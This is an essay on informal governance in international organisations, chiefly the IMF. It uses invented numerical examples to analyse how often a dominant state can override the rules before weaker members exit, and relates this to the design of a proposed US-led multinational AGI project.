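# How far a dominant state can override the rules of an international organisation before weaker members leave, and what this implies for a multinational AGI project

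## What is the bargain between a dominant state and weaker members?

An international organisation is a body that states set up by treaty to do things they would do less well alone. The treaty gives each member rights, usually including a vote. But members differ greatly in wealth and power, and the strongest often gets its way in ways the treaty does not provide for. Its ability to do this is limited because the other members joined expecting to gain something. If they stop gaining, they can leave, or stay and stop cooperating.

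The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, is the best-studied case. Each member pays in a quota, which determines its votes and how much it can borrow, and in the 1990s the rules capped ordinary loans at 300 percent of quota. In *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*, the political scientist Randall Stone (2008) studied six crises that threatened to spread across borders and found that the IMF exceeded the cap in such emergencies. Finance officials from the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies settled the size of the loan informally, usually on a conference call, with the United States in the central role. The IMF's Executive Board, which represents all members, then approved it. For South Korea in 1997, the officials met in an airline lounge at Kennedy Airport in New York, according to *Asian Flu*, a chapter of the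 IMF's official history. They declined for the moment to commit their governments' money and left the rescue to the IMF. Eight days later the Board approved $21 billion, or 1,938 percent of Korea's quota.

The Board's vote is formal governance, which means decision by written rules such as voting shares, vetoes and committee procedure. The dealings among the G7 officials are informal governance, which Stone (2013) defines in *Informal governance in international organizations* as unwritten rules and shared expectations that substantially modify or replace the written ones. An override is a narrower concept, an intervention by which the dominant state gets an outcome that the ordinary rules would not have produced. The dominant state is the member whose resources and alternatives far exceed everyone else's.

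Overrides are easy to overcount. The loan to Korea broke no written rule, because the Fund's rules had long contained an "exceptional circumstances clause". Stone also found that in most of the six crises the United States wanted roughly what the other G7 governments and the IMF's own staff wanted, so it usually wasn't forcing anything on them. The conditions attached to the Korean loan are a better candidate for an override. Under ordinary procedure, even the Board's directors stay out of loan negotiations. But the US Treasury sent an official to Seoul, who stayed in the same hotel as the IMF's team, and the Fund's chief negotiator ended up bargaining with the US and Korean governments at once. Washington was pressing for a broad set of reforms, including fewer barriers to foreign capital, partly out of conviction and partly, according to the IMF history, because US companies that competed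 with Korean ones had lobbied for them.

Writing down an informal practice does not remove the pressure that produced it. In 2002 the Fund adopted written criteria for very large loans, replacing a largely discretionary practice. *Main Findings*, from the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2024 review of those criteria, reports that when strategic considerations conflicted with them, the Fund made ad hoc changes, such as an exemption in 2010 for crises that threatened the wider financial system.

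### What each side gets

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) asks how the United States could exercise a controlling interest in the IMF when it held about 17 percent of the votes. Part of the answer is its formal power to block decisions. Amending the IMF's founding treaty takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States could block any amendment alone, and an IMF pamphlet on the Fund's governance describes the veto over major decisions as an important American instrument. But a veto can't get a decision adopted. For that, Stone argues, the United States acts like a minority shareholder who runs a company because the other shareholders don't make the effort. It has more diplomats, better information and a treasury department in the same city as the IMF's headquarters. The other members mostly let it lead because their interests rarely conflict with American ones. When they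 do conflict, the others may be forced to defer. Stone reports that the United States firmly rebuffed Japan when it tried to influence the programmes for Indonesia and Korea.

The most obvious reason for a dominant state to work through an organisation is that other members supply some of the money. When Korea drew the first $5.6 billion of its IMF loan, it received seven currencies, and US dollars made up only about 36 percent of the total. An organisation can also act when domestic politics prevent the dominant state from acting. In January 1995 President Clinton asked Congress for $40 billion in loan guarantees for Mexico. When Congress resisted, he dropped the request and offered up to $20 billion from a Treasury fund, and the IMF's Board promptly approved up to $17.8 billion more.

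The dominant state also gains acceptance for its actions, which is harder to measure. Stone argues in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that organisations give credibility and legitimacy to efforts that would otherwise lack them, and that this often decides whether other states cooperate. He says this applies even to war, where the United States needs help least, because force costs it less and works better when it acts alongside an international organisation. An organisation that visibly did whatever Washington wanted could not provide this credibility or legitimacy, because its approval would add nothing to Washington's own.

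In return, weaker members, who here include rich allies such as Japan and Germany, get predictability and more say over the organisation's standard procedures than their resources would otherwise give them. The organisation is predictable because it follows those procedures whenever the dominant state has no pressing interest in the matter at hand, which is most of the time. Stone found this pattern in data on ninety-six countries that borrowed from the IMF between 1992 and 2002. Signs of American influence appeared only where the borrower was both important to the United States and in serious need. Other borrowers dealt with a staff that had broad authority and adjusted its conditions to local circumstances.

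Stone describes this as an exchange across time. The dominant state takes temporary control when it has intense interests at stake, and gives up more than its share of formal control the rest of the time. States rarely write this deal down. It allows these exceptions because a state that can do well on its own cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it, since everyone can see that it would be better off breaking the promise. Weaker states can make that promise credibly because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it. A treaty with no room for exceptions would therefore bind only the members that would comply anyway.

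Weaker members still choose how much authority to hand over, and they seem to take the dominant state into account when they do. Stone thinks governments worry less about losing control of the organisation's staff, the danger stressed in the usual account of delegation, than about the strongest member capturing the organisation. They hand over a lot of authority where they expect to agree on long-run aims, as the IMF's main shareholders broadly do about financial stabilisation and open markets, and much less where they expect lasting conflict. The World Trade Organization, for example, judges disputes under existing rules but does not make new ones. European governments have given the European Union wide powers in areas where their interests match and only a limited role in foreign policy.

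Some scholars doubt that explanations of informal practice should start with power. Informal practice is fast and discreet, as a financial crisis requires, so perhaps all members want it. In the special issue that Stone introduced in 2013, Mareike Kleine argues that governments making European Union law depart from the treaty's voting rules to accommodate whichever of them faces trouble at home, and that state power has little to do with it. This seems right but incomplete. Stone's own work on the IMF also counts flexibility and speed as benefits of informality. But a practice that is useful to every member can still be far more useful to one, and where a single state dominates, it is well placed to decide when the exception applies. The European Union has no such member, which may be why the two lines of research reach different answers.

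### Outside options and participation constraints

A state's outside option is what it would get if it left the organisation or had never joined. Outside, a small borrower might face a financial crisis with no lender, while the United States might act alone or with a few chosen allies. The participation constraint is the condition that membership, with all the overrides a state should expect, must be worth at least as much to it as its outside option. The constraint can hold even when a member bitterly resents a particular override, because it depends on the total value of membership over time.

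As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an organisation that always followed its written rules would be worth 10 a year to a weaker member, each override reduces that value by 20, and leaving would give the member 6 a year. If overrides happen one year in five, membership is worth 6 a year on average, the same as leaving. If they happen more often, the member should leave.

The dominant state has a participation constraint too, and overrides push it the other way. Say the strictly rule-bound organisation is worth 8 to the dominant state, acting alone is worth 10, and each override brings it 20. It will stay only if it can override at least one year in ten. Anywhere between one year in ten and one year in five, both sides do better inside than outside, and a bargain is possible. Now let the dominant state's alternatives improve, so that acting alone is worth 13. It needs an override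 every fourth year, which is more than the weaker member will bear, and no frequency suits both. (These sums ignore the damage that overrides do to the organisation's standing, which Stone's model includes.)

The second constraint gets less attention than the first, but it explains why weaker members tolerate overrides. They do so to keep the dominant state involved. Dominant states have sometimes bypassed organisations that refused to give way. Stone gives the example of the United Nations Security Council, which the United States marginalised when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. The United States remained a member throughout but used the Council less, and an organisation is worth less to its other members when its strongest member does that.

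This is also why good alternatives give a state power. Stone calls it structural power when a state has attractive outside options and using them would harm other states. A state with structural power does best when it never has to use it, because the others adjust their demands in advance. Few states besides the dominant one have much of it. Stone notes that members of the European Union can sometimes threaten to leave another organisation, but only as a group, and only because their commitment to one another is so strong.

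### Three meanings of legitimacy

Writers on this subject constantly say that overrides cost an organisation its legitimacy, and they do not all mean the same thing.

*A theory of international organization* (2011), the chapter of *Controlling Institutions* that lays out Stone's argument, defines an organisation's legitimacy as states' voluntary participation in it. This definition is attractive because an observer can check it against behaviour by looking at which states join, pay, attend and comply.

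Many other political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean a belief among officials and citizens that an institution has a right to rule and that its members therefore ought to obey it. Researchers look for this belief in surveys and interviews as well as in conduct. Philosophers often ask instead whether the institution actually has a moral right to rule, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides that question further, distinguishing between being justified in issuing and enforcing commands, having the power to impose duties, and having a right to rule.

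An institution can easily have one of these three kinds of legitimacy without another. A government in a financial crisis may sign up to an IMF programme while most of its citizens think the Fund has no right to tell them what to do. The Fund then has Stone's kind of legitimacy but not the second. A public can also believe sincerely in an institution that has no moral claim on it, and a perfectly just organisation can lose its members if they get a better offer elsewhere.

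From here on, "legitimacy" without a qualifier means voluntary participation, since the question is what weaker members will do. A legitimacy cost is the loss of willing participation, compliance or trust that an override causes. Beliefs affect legitimacy in this sense because they change behaviour. For example, a government will find it harder to pay in or comply if its voters think the organisation is a foreign power's tool. A weakness of this definition is that a state with no alternative counts as participating voluntarily, however little it likes the terms, so continued membership is poor evidence that members are content.

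### Why the question arises for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. In a multinational AGI project, several governments would sponsor and oversee the building of such a system. No such project exists, but *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a work in progress from the research organisation Forethought, includes a proposal that closely resembles the bargain described above. The United States would lead the project and run it day to day, and other countries would have meaningful influence over a relatively small number of decisions. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global communications satellite network.

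Forethought argues that this narrow division of control makes the plan more feasible and less likely to become bureaucratic. But it also means that the other members' protection would rest on a short list of decisions, which may be the very ones the dominant state wants to override. The stakes could be far higher than at the IMF. Forethought considers it possible that, if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government. Under its proposal, countries that never join would also receive broad benefits. That may well make the project more acceptable to the rest of the world, but it also makes leaving more attractive to every member, because a government that would keep most of the benefits after leaving has less reason to tolerate overrides.

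## How does the theory set a limit on override?

A weaker member deciding whether to stay has to guess how often the dominant state will override the rules. That depends on how often the dominant state wants something it can't get under the rules, and on what it would lose by overriding them. Stone's theory of informal governance is largely about this loss and why weaker members would want it to be high, but not too high.

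### Power inside and outside the rules

Stone distinguishes three sources of influence. Formal power is the power the rules give a member, and it determines what the organisation does in ordinary times. Informal power is the ability to get a desired outcome, at some sacrifice, by going around the normal channels, for example by lobbying the organisation's chief executive or influencing its agenda. Structural power comes from the alternatives a state has outside the organisation.

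Formal power gives even the United States a useful advantage in everyday business, but far from full control. *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) cites a US State Department report from April 1978 on the international lenders, which had voted on more than 500 loans since the start of 1977. The United States had voted against ten and abstained on seventeen, and the lenders approved all 27. At the World Bank today, the United States holds about 16 percent of the votes, and a simple majority decides on ordinary loans. A loan that the United States supports therefore needs the agreement of members holding about 40 percent of the remaining votes, and a loan it opposes needs about 60 percent.

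These defeats are compatible with American dominance if the United States didn't care much about them, and Stone's theory implies that it would let small defeats pass. But this explanation can be tested only if a researcher can judge how much a state cares before seeing whether it intervened. Otherwise, every defeat will look unimportant and every intervention vital. Stone deals with this problem at the IMF by predicting in advance which borrowers will get exceptions.

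Informal power gives states much of the influence that their votes don't, and weaker states have some of it too. In the special issue that Stone introduced in 2013, Kevin Morrison found that in the 1980s poor countries with a seat on the World Bank's board received more than their share of its aid to the poorest countries.

Structural power makes informal pressure more effective. In the G7, for example, the United States could gain leverage by threatening to move discussions to a smaller or larger group. Stone notes that Italy, which owed its seat to France, and Canada, which owed its seat to the United States, had a particular interest in keeping the major players satisfied with the G7.

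### Why weaker members concede exceptions

A dominant state can't credibly promise to obey rules that would badly hurt it, so the other members have to accommodate it. They could give it permanent control, perhaps through a majority of the votes. It would then have no need for overrides, but it would also decide even the matters it barely cared about, and the others would have little reason to join. An informal exception is better for them because the ordinary rules still decide most things. Stone therefore treats informality as a concession by weak states to strong ones. The treaty doesn't have to grant this concession, because a powerful state will find ways to tilt decisions in its favour unless somebody stops it.

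Under this arrangement, the dominant state decides what counts as an emergency, and it will be tempted to treat every inconvenience as one. The treaty doesn't define the term, so the other members can't hold that state to a definition. In Stone's theory, the dominant state is restrained by what it loses when it overrides the rules. If it loses something each time, it will override them only when it expects to gain more than it loses, which excludes minor grievances.

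### What makes an override expensive

The penalty for overriding the rules is usually bad publicity, according to Stone. If the penalty is too light, manipulation becomes routine and the votes weaker members received in exchange lose their value. But the dominant state may disengage if the penalty is too heavy, so weaker members have a reason to tolerate back channels they could close.

When members design the organisation, they influence how hard it is for a dominant state to override the rules. In *Conclusions*, the final chapter of *Controlling Institutions*, Stone (2011) calls the choice of procedures that encourage or discredit informal power a critical step in institutional design. The most important part of that choice is delegation, or whom the members authorise to take decisions on their behalf.

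Judges are hard to influence because they have to justify their rulings by legal reasoning, and nearly everyone considers it improper for a government to put pressure on them. Stone's example is the dispute procedure of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Executives with broad discretion are much easier to influence, because they can change a decision without explaining it to anyone. The IMF works this way, with a strong management that negotiates in private and a weak Executive Board. The Fund has published far more about its lending conditions in recent decades, but Stone wrote in 2013 that the Board was as weak as before and that members still couldn't see how the Fund reached its decisions. Where governments make the decisions themselves, as in a legislature, the difficulty is somewhere in between. They deliberate in the open, but a powerful state can still influence what reaches the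 agenda.

Courts offer only partial protection. Malis and colleagues cite research finding that the WTO's judges have sometimes avoided ruling against the United States, and that powerful members can affect who sits on its appellate body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. They also mention that the first Trump administration effectively suspended that body. Stone's theory would predict this kind of reaction when a dominant state finds an institution too difficult to influence, although domestic trade politics could also explain the suspension.

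Members can also make informal influence harder to exert later. The advantage that Morrison found for countries on the World Bank's board shrank and eventually disappeared after the Bank tied its aid to staff assessments of each country's performance on earlier projects. This is good evidence that a formal rule can curb informal influence. But that influence belonged to poor countries, and the reform happened because the United States and other large donors made their contributions depend on it. Morrison's case therefore doesn't show whether weaker members could impose a similar rule on the dominant state.

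### Stone's game and a worked illustration

Stone models the argument as a game in the third chapter of *Controlling Institutions*. A game here is a formal description of who can do what, in what order, and what each player gets as a result. Malis and colleagues describe Stone's game as one of complete information, in which every player knows the others' aims and options. The organisation's staff make no strategic choices, and the dominant state can veto a decision after the organisation has made it.

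The solution to such a game is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Stone treats the organisation's design as part of the equilibrium. Members settle on rules that the leading state and the other members all prefer to leaving, given how they expect the leading state to behave afterwards.

A simpler calculation shows how the two participation constraints push the cost of an override in opposite directions. The numbers are invented and the equations are not Stone's. Suppose that membership is worth *a* to a weaker member in an ordinary year, and that the member loses *b* in a year when the dominant state overrides the rules. Its outside option is worth *o* a year, and *p* is the probability of an override in any given year. The member stays as long as

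(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb* ≥ *o*.

With *a* = 10, *b* = 20 and *o* = 1, the condition becomes 10 − 30*p* ≥ 1, so the member stays as long as *p* is at most 0.30.

The dominant state's behaviour determines *p*. Suppose that its temptation each year, meaning the amount it would gain from an override, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 40. The state also loses *c* if it overrides, so it does so only when the temptation is greater than *c*. The probability of that, *p*, is (40 − *c*)/40. To keep *p* at 0.30 or below, *c* must be at least 28.

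The dominant state also has to want to stay. Suppose it stays only if overrides bring it an average net gain of at least 3 a year, because otherwise it would do better alone. In a year when it overrides, its gain exceeds the cost by (40 − *c*)/2 on average. Multiplying this by the probability of an override gives an average net gain of (40 − *c*)²/80 a year. When *c* is 28, this is only 1.8. It reaches 3 only if *c* is at most about 24.5.

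No cost satisfies both sides. At a cost of 24.5, the dominant state would override the rules in about 39 percent of years, and the weaker member would leave. The member would stay at that frequency only if an ordinary year were worth about 14.3 to it instead of 10. The dominant state can make up the difference by giving up votes and letting the others run routine business, which is the exchange Stone describes.

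This only works if the dominant state loses little by making the concession. Suppose that giving up formal control loses it 1 a year, so that it now needs an average of 4 from overrides. Then *c* can't be above about 22, overrides happen in about 45 percent of years, and the member needs about 18 in an ordinary year. Every further concession raises the amount the dominant state needs from overrides. The two sides can agree only if control over ordinary decisions is worth much more to the weaker members than to the dominant state. That is plausible at a lender that handles hundreds of small loans, but much less so in an organisation that takes only a few decisions, all of them important to its strongest member.

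The calculation also treats the weaker members as identical, but some have better alternatives than others. A member whose outside option was worth 4 would leave if overrides happened in more than one year in five. The limit on override is therefore likely to be a series of thresholds, and the organisation could survive if the dominant state crossed only the first few.

### What happens when power or interests change

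Stone predicts more informality where power is more unequal and where the leading state's interests are more volatile. Other members have to accommodate a state more when its alternatives are much better than theirs, and if its interests are volatile, nobody can list its future emergencies in a treaty. The European Union (EU), for example, handles security policy more informally than trade.

As power spreads, more states can manipulate the agenda, and members become unwilling to delegate much authority because a rival could capture it. Deep cooperation then requires more transparent and legalised procedures. In Stone's account, European integration stayed limited for many years, until the leading states wanted deeper integration enough to accept the formal constraints of the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty.

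Stone also argues that as the United States loses structural power, it has to act with more restraint to keep other states willing to participate, and formal rules should matter more. The invented numbers above show the same pattern. If the dominant state's alternatives get worse, so that it would stay for an average gain of 1 a year from overrides instead of 3, it can accept a cost as high as 31. Any cost between 28 and 31 then suits both sides, and the weaker member no longer needs anything extra in ordinary years.

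Restraint depends on the dominant state's temptations staying roughly the same. Suppose the members have settled on a cost of 30, and the largest possible temptation then rises from 40 to 60. Overrides go from one year in four to one year in two. The weaker member's average return falls from 2.5 to −5, so it leaves. The dominant state's average gain from overrides rises from 1.25 to 7.5 for as long as anyone stays. Raising the cost to 42 would keep the weaker member in and still give the dominant state 2.7 a year, which is more than it needs. But the dominant state would have to accept a reform that cut its immediate gains by almost two-thirds. Stone expected such a situation to endanger the organisation's legitimacy, and thought in 2011 that the IMF and the WTO already showed signs of this.

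These predictions are hard to test. If governments foresee how the dominant state will behave, they will design the organisation so that nobody wants to leave. Full membership could then mean that the dominant state is just short of the limit or nowhere near it. But governments may not be that far-sighted. Stone notes that the contributors to the special issue disagree about this. Some assume that states design institutions with rational expectations, while Morrison found that nobody had anticipated the influence of poor countries on the World Bank's board. If governments learn from their mistakes, some will cross the limit before they discover where it is.

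In the special issue, Obydenkova and Libman studied the Commonwealth of Independent States, the Russian-led association of former Soviet republics, whose members decide treaty by treaty whether to take part. They found that the more democratic members signed fewer treaties, because their aims differed from Moscow's. After allowing for that, the members most willing to sign were those with the best exit options, meaning advanced market reforms and energy independence. A likely explanation is that signing is safer for a state that can get out again, even though such a state should have less reason to please Russia. If so, a weaker member's alternatives affect how much authority it will risk handing over, as well as when it leaves.

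### Influence without an intervention

The losses from an override can restrain the dominant state only when it intervenes. But staff who know what it wants may give it much of that without being asked, and Malis and colleagues have modelled how this happens.

In the model, a secretariat proposes development projects, and a dominant state and many other members decide whether to fund them. The other members care about how much development a project will bring, plus any private benefit to themselves. In the simplest version, the dominant state cares only about the project's political value. The secretariat only wants approvals. Preparing a proposal takes work and a rejection damages the secretariat's reputation, so it considers how likely a project is to pass before proposing it. A project that the dominant state supports needs fewer votes from the other members, so the secretariat will propose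 it on weaker evidence of quality. As a result, the projects it proposes with the dominant state's backing have lower developmental value on average than those it proposes without it.

This is a loss for the weaker members, but there is no override for anyone to publicise or punish. If a design made open intervention very damaging to the dominant state, that state might rely more on this less visible influence. Weaker members who counted only open interventions would then underestimate how much they were giving up as members.

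The secretariat's expertise reduces this kind of influence. The other members trust an expert secretariat's assessments and approve good projects on their merits, so it has less need of the dominant state's support. Malis and colleagues find that a very expert secretariat can satisfy the other members without giving the dominant state anything, and the dominant state then prefers to leave. If the secretariat has too little expertise, the other members leave because the projects aren't worth their money. Staff expertise, like the cost of an override, must therefore be at a level where both the dominant state and the other members prefer to stay.

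Their model gives a similar result for votes. The other members do best if the dominant state has a large share, but not one large enough to pass or block projects alone. If it had that much power, the secretariat would serve only that state's interests, and outside some trivial cases the others would have no reason to join. The veto in Stone's game is compatible with this result because it fits a different kind of decision. Stone's model better describes questions such as amending the IMF's founding treaty, where the United States has enough votes to block a change. Their model is about routine loans, which the United States doesn't have enough votes to block.

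Malis and colleagues are also more specific than Stone about which members need a reason to stay. A country that borrows from a development bank has an obvious one. Germany pays in, receives no loans and could run an aid programme by itself. In their model, such a country stays for other governments' money and a staff able to identify good projects, neither of which it could get alone.

### Kleine's account: rules that bend for any government in trouble

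In 2007 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a legal definition of wine as a product made from grapes. The definition would have forced makers of *Ebbelwoi*, a cider from the German state of Hesse whose name means "apple wine", to rename it. The cider makers lobbied hard, and the parties in Hesse's election campaign competed to denounce Brussels. Under the treaty, the other governments could have outvoted Germany. Instead they referred the proposal to an informal committee, which accommodated the German complaint and asked for nothing in return.

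Kleine's *Informal Governance in the European Union* (2013) uses this episode to illustrate an explanation of informality that doesn't depend on a dominant state. Common rules sometimes do sudden, concentrated harm to a group that nobody had thought about. The group presses its government to delay or defy the rule. Open defiance would hurt every member by weakening everyone's confidence that the others will comply. So the governments share an unwritten norm of departing from the rules to help any government that faces unmanageable pressure at home.

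A government can abuse this norm by pretending to be in trouble. Kleine argues that writing the norm down wouldn't help, because nobody can specify in advance which domestic pressures will justify an exception. Somebody has to judge each case, and in the EU this job has fallen to the government holding the presidency of the Council of Ministers, which rotates every six months. As Stone summarises the argument, a government with no stake in the matter can use the presidency to broker a compromise that the others trust, while one that wants an exception for itself leaves the question to its successor. In Stone's own theory, serious cases are instead separated from minor ones by what a state loses when it overrides the rules.

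Stone and Kleine both trace informal governance to an implicit agreement that members must sometimes accommodate important interests in order to keep cooperating, as do most studies, according to Kleine (2012) in *Knowing your limits*. They disagree about whose interests count and how informality affects legitimacy. Stone expects informality to favour the powerful and make other states less willing to take part. Kleine thinks it makes the EU more legitimate because it gives a hearing to the people a decision affects most. If she is right, a departure from the rules can make membership more valuable, and an observer who counted every departure as an override would overestimate how close an organisation was to the limit.

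The cider story fits both theories, because Germany is the EU's largest member and a theory based on power would also predict that it gets its way. Kleine has stronger evidence from more than fifty small case studies of EU lawmaking since 1958. In the part of this research published in the special issue, she found no sign that deference depended on a state's resources. Stone replies that these were routine laws with low stakes for most governments, and that the result might have been different for the euro-zone bailouts, where critical German interests were involved. Kleine's book leaves out monetary policy and foreign and security policy, so its findings don't contradict this reply. They still show that power explains little about everyday departures from the rules in at least one important organisation. Stone's theory is more convincing where the stakes are high and one state has much better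 alternatives than the rest.

### Verdier's objection: states of comparable power

Verdier (2015), in *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*, accepts that Stone's model captures American ambivalence towards international organisations, but objects that it applies only to a particular distribution of power. The model explains why one superpower gets to suspend the rules, but not why states of roughly equal strength so often cooperate through informal agreements when none of them has a special claim to exceptions.

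Informality should be a problem for such states because it makes cheating easy. A treaty takes effort to negotiate and ratify, and a government that makes this effort shows the others that it is serious. An informal agreement takes no such effort, so a state that intends to cheat can join as easily as one that intends to cooperate. Verdier points out that governments can't be sure who is like-minded without a signal that takes effort to send, which informal agreements lack. This weakens the usual answer to the problem, which is that like-minded states don't need binding rules.

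Verdier's solution is also an outside option, but here every state has one, because it can turn to another partner. An exploited state can switch, so it can't be exploited for long and doesn't need to know in advance whom to trust. In Verdier's model, this is enough to sustain informal cooperation even with states that have a mild incentive to cheat. Informal cooperation should therefore be more common when states can change partners freely than when rigid alliances tie them down. Verdier finds this pattern in two centuries of security agreements. Governments made more use of informal instruments under the Concert of Europe, the system of consultation among the great powers after the Napoleonic Wars, and again after the Cold War.

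Stone and Verdier use "informal" in different senses, so Stone's expectation of more formal rules as power becomes more equal doesn't necessarily contradict Verdier's theory. Verdier means agreements that are vague and not legally binding, while Stone mostly means setting aside rules inside an organisation that has them. The historical evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two theories. The years after the Cold War fit both, because the United States was unrivalled and states were free to change partners. The Concert of Europe, with several great powers and no single leader, fits Verdier better.

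Verdier's objection matters most for an organisation with two or three strong members rather than one. Each could resist the others' overrides by taking its cooperation elsewhere, and the weaker members might be able to choose whom to follow. Stone instead assumes that most members have nowhere comparable to go, and the limit on override depends on the dominant state's own interest in keeping them.

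## Why does it matter whether an override is seen?

In Stone's theory, an override harms a dominant state mainly through bad publicity, so a state that could act unseen would have much less reason to hold back. Embarrassment alone does a powerful government little harm, but publicity still restrains it because other people behave differently once they know. How much harm the state suffers depends on who finds out.

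### How publicity turns into a cost

A weaker member can't observe how willing the dominant state is to override the rules, so it has to infer this from what it sees. Suppose, as in the invented numbers above, that a member stays as long as it expects overrides in no more than 30 percent of years. At first it is 80 percent confident that the dominant state is restrained and overrides the rules one year in ten. It sees a 20 percent chance that the state is a habitual offender and overrides them every second year. It therefore expects overrides in 18 percent of years, and it stays.

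The member then sees an override. A habitual offender is five times as likely as a restrained state to override the rules in a given year. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the member should now put the chance that it is dealing with a habitual offender at 56 percent. It leaves because it now expects overrides in 32 percent of later years. The loss from that single override would not have driven it out, because it had always expected a few.

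Members learn nothing of this kind if they already know how the dominant state behaves. Stone's game assumes that they do, so it can't explain why an override would change anyone's estimate. Real governments know much less, especially after an election puts new people in charge of the dominant state.

Publicity also makes it easier for members to resist together. Suppose ten governments dislike an override, and the dominant state would punish a lone protester but would have to give way if six protested together. All ten may privately know what happened and still keep quiet, because none can tell whether the others know or would join in. A leaked document or a public speech informs them all at once, and each can see that the others have heard. Game theorists call this common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Members with common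 knowledge of an override may still not resist it, but without that knowledge they would find it hard to start resisting together.

Governments must also answer to their own publics. A finance minister who would have accepted an override may have to object once newspapers report it and the opposition asks what the country gets for its contributions.

The organisation's staff can lose credibility too. Members rely on staff assessments because they can't check everything themselves. If members learn that one assessment was written to please the dominant state, they have to discount the rest, including the honest ones. In the model by Malis and colleagues, members expect the staff to favour the dominant state and allow for it, so an override would damage the staff's credibility only if members had underestimated this bias.

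A loss of credibility can spread from one subject to another. Morse (2025), in *Information Fragmentation and Global Governance in Hard Times*, writes that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the COVID-19 emergency too late, which damaged its credibility and made it harder for it to answer false claims about treatments and vaccines. Morse doesn't attribute the delay to an override, but staff whom members suspected of taking orders from a powerful state would probably face the same difficulty.

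### When governments know and their publics don't

Governments usually find out about an override before anyone else, because their diplomats work inside the organisation and some governments are the override's targets. The Korean government, for example, almost certainly knew about the US Treasury's part in the 1997 loan talks. Secrecy in international organisations therefore often hides information from voters more than from other governments.

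An override that only governments know about can still change their estimates and their trust in the staff. But a government in that position can privately accept a favour on some other matter as compensation and never explain why it put up with the override. Once its voters know, it has to show them something in return or at least protest in public.

Voters also judge an override on different information from their government, which can weigh it against everything else that membership brings. A voter may have heard of the organisation only because of the scandal. Publicity could therefore push a government out of an organisation that was still worth belonging to. It could also fade within a month, and much of the disagreement about hypocrisy in American foreign policy is about which outcome is more likely.

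### Why dominant states are exposed to charges of hypocrisy

*Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity* (Finnemore, 2008) explains that even a unipole, a state with no rival of comparable power, needs others to accept its power as legitimate if it is to use that power effectively. Professing no principles would therefore be a poor choice, even though it would avoid all charges of hypocrisy. Only others can give that acceptance, so seeking it gives them some influence over the state. The state usually wins it by working through institutions and laws, which then develop a logic of their own that it finds hard to control. Sooner or later the rules conflict with something the state badly wants, and it breaks them while continuing to praise them.

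Finnemore argues that hypocrisy used with judgement lets a state pursue its interests without giving up its ideals, but that unrestrained hypocrisy undermines the legitimacy of its power. The more impartial an organisation looks, the more its approval is worth to the dominant state, and the more there is to lose if someone documents an override.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2024) objects that calling unequal treatment hypocritical treats states like citizens of a liberal democracy, whom the law must treat as equals. States differ widely, and the United States has interests and obligations across the world that Belgium doesn't. This is a reasonable defence of an organisation that openly gives its strongest member special rights, but it doesn't excuse breaking a promise to follow the same rules as everyone else, which most overrides do.

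*Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (Farrell, 2013) reproduces an article by Farrell and Finnemore about two large leaks of classified American documents. Chelsea Manning, an army private, had given diplomatic cables to WikiLeaks, and Edward Snowden, a former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), had disclosed American surveillance programmes. Most experts already assumed that the United States bugged European institutions and attacked Chinese computers. Farrell and Finnemore argue that the leaks did damage because they confirmed this with documents.

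They argue that allies had kept quiet because the allies benefited from things the United States provided for everybody and feared that public criticism would make it more selfish. The United States could also punish critics, for instance by downgrading trade relations. The allies therefore complained in private, which they could do only while they could plausibly claim not to know what it was doing. China had also avoided direct accusations, to protect its relationship with Washington. After Snowden's disclosures, silence would have looked weak, so a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson publicly accused the United States of hypocrisy.

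*More on US hypocrisy* (Farrell, 2014) includes a reply from Michael Cohen, a fellow at the Century Foundation think tank, who argued that allies would do very little about American hypocrisy. Cohen pointed to the years after the attacks of September 2001, when torture, detention and the Iraq war opened a wide gap between American principles and conduct. Germany's chancellor won re-election in 2002 while campaigning against an invasion of Iraq, yet the alliance survived. Germany might be angry that the NSA had bugged Angela Merkel's phone, Cohen wrote, but it would not leave the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO). He also quoted Robert Gates, the defence secretary at the time of the Manning leak, who said that other governments deal with the United States mostly because they need it.

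Farrell and Finnemore answered that leaders might well prefer to ignore such revelations but that their voters wouldn't let them. Their best example is Brazil, where they think President Dilma Rousseff would probably have liked to ignore the news that the NSA had spied on the state oil company. Public anger instead led her to cut back relations with Washington and propose a law against exporting Brazilians' personal data. In a comment below the exchange, Farrell called this a bet that some publics would stop politicians from returning to business as usual, and conceded that the opposite bet was also reasonable.

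Farrell and Finnemore's predictions have a mixed record. They wrote in 2013 that Washington had been forced to abandon its public campaign against Chinese hacking, but in May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. They also forecast a serious transatlantic fight over data, and in 2015 the European Union's Court of Justice struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, in a case that grew out of Snowden's disclosures. No ally left NATO, which supports Cohen's view that exposure doesn't make states give up an organisation they depend on, but Farrell and Finnemore were right that it can make them cooperate less on particular matters, which is a form of partial exit.

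### If everyone knew, what changed?

The speech that Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026 is a good test of these ideas. He said that countries like Canada "knew the story of the international rules-based order was partially false" (Carney, *Davos 2026*, 2026). They knew that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them and that trade rules applied unevenly. In his account, they went along because the fiction was useful, as American dominance helped to provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security.

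Carney's speech is evidence against the simplest version of the visibility argument, which is that weaker members will resist overrides once they know about them, because Canada knew for decades without objecting. The speech also fits poorly with Farrell and Finnemore's argument, since Carney was still urging allies to stop pretending more than twelve years after Snowden leaked the documents.

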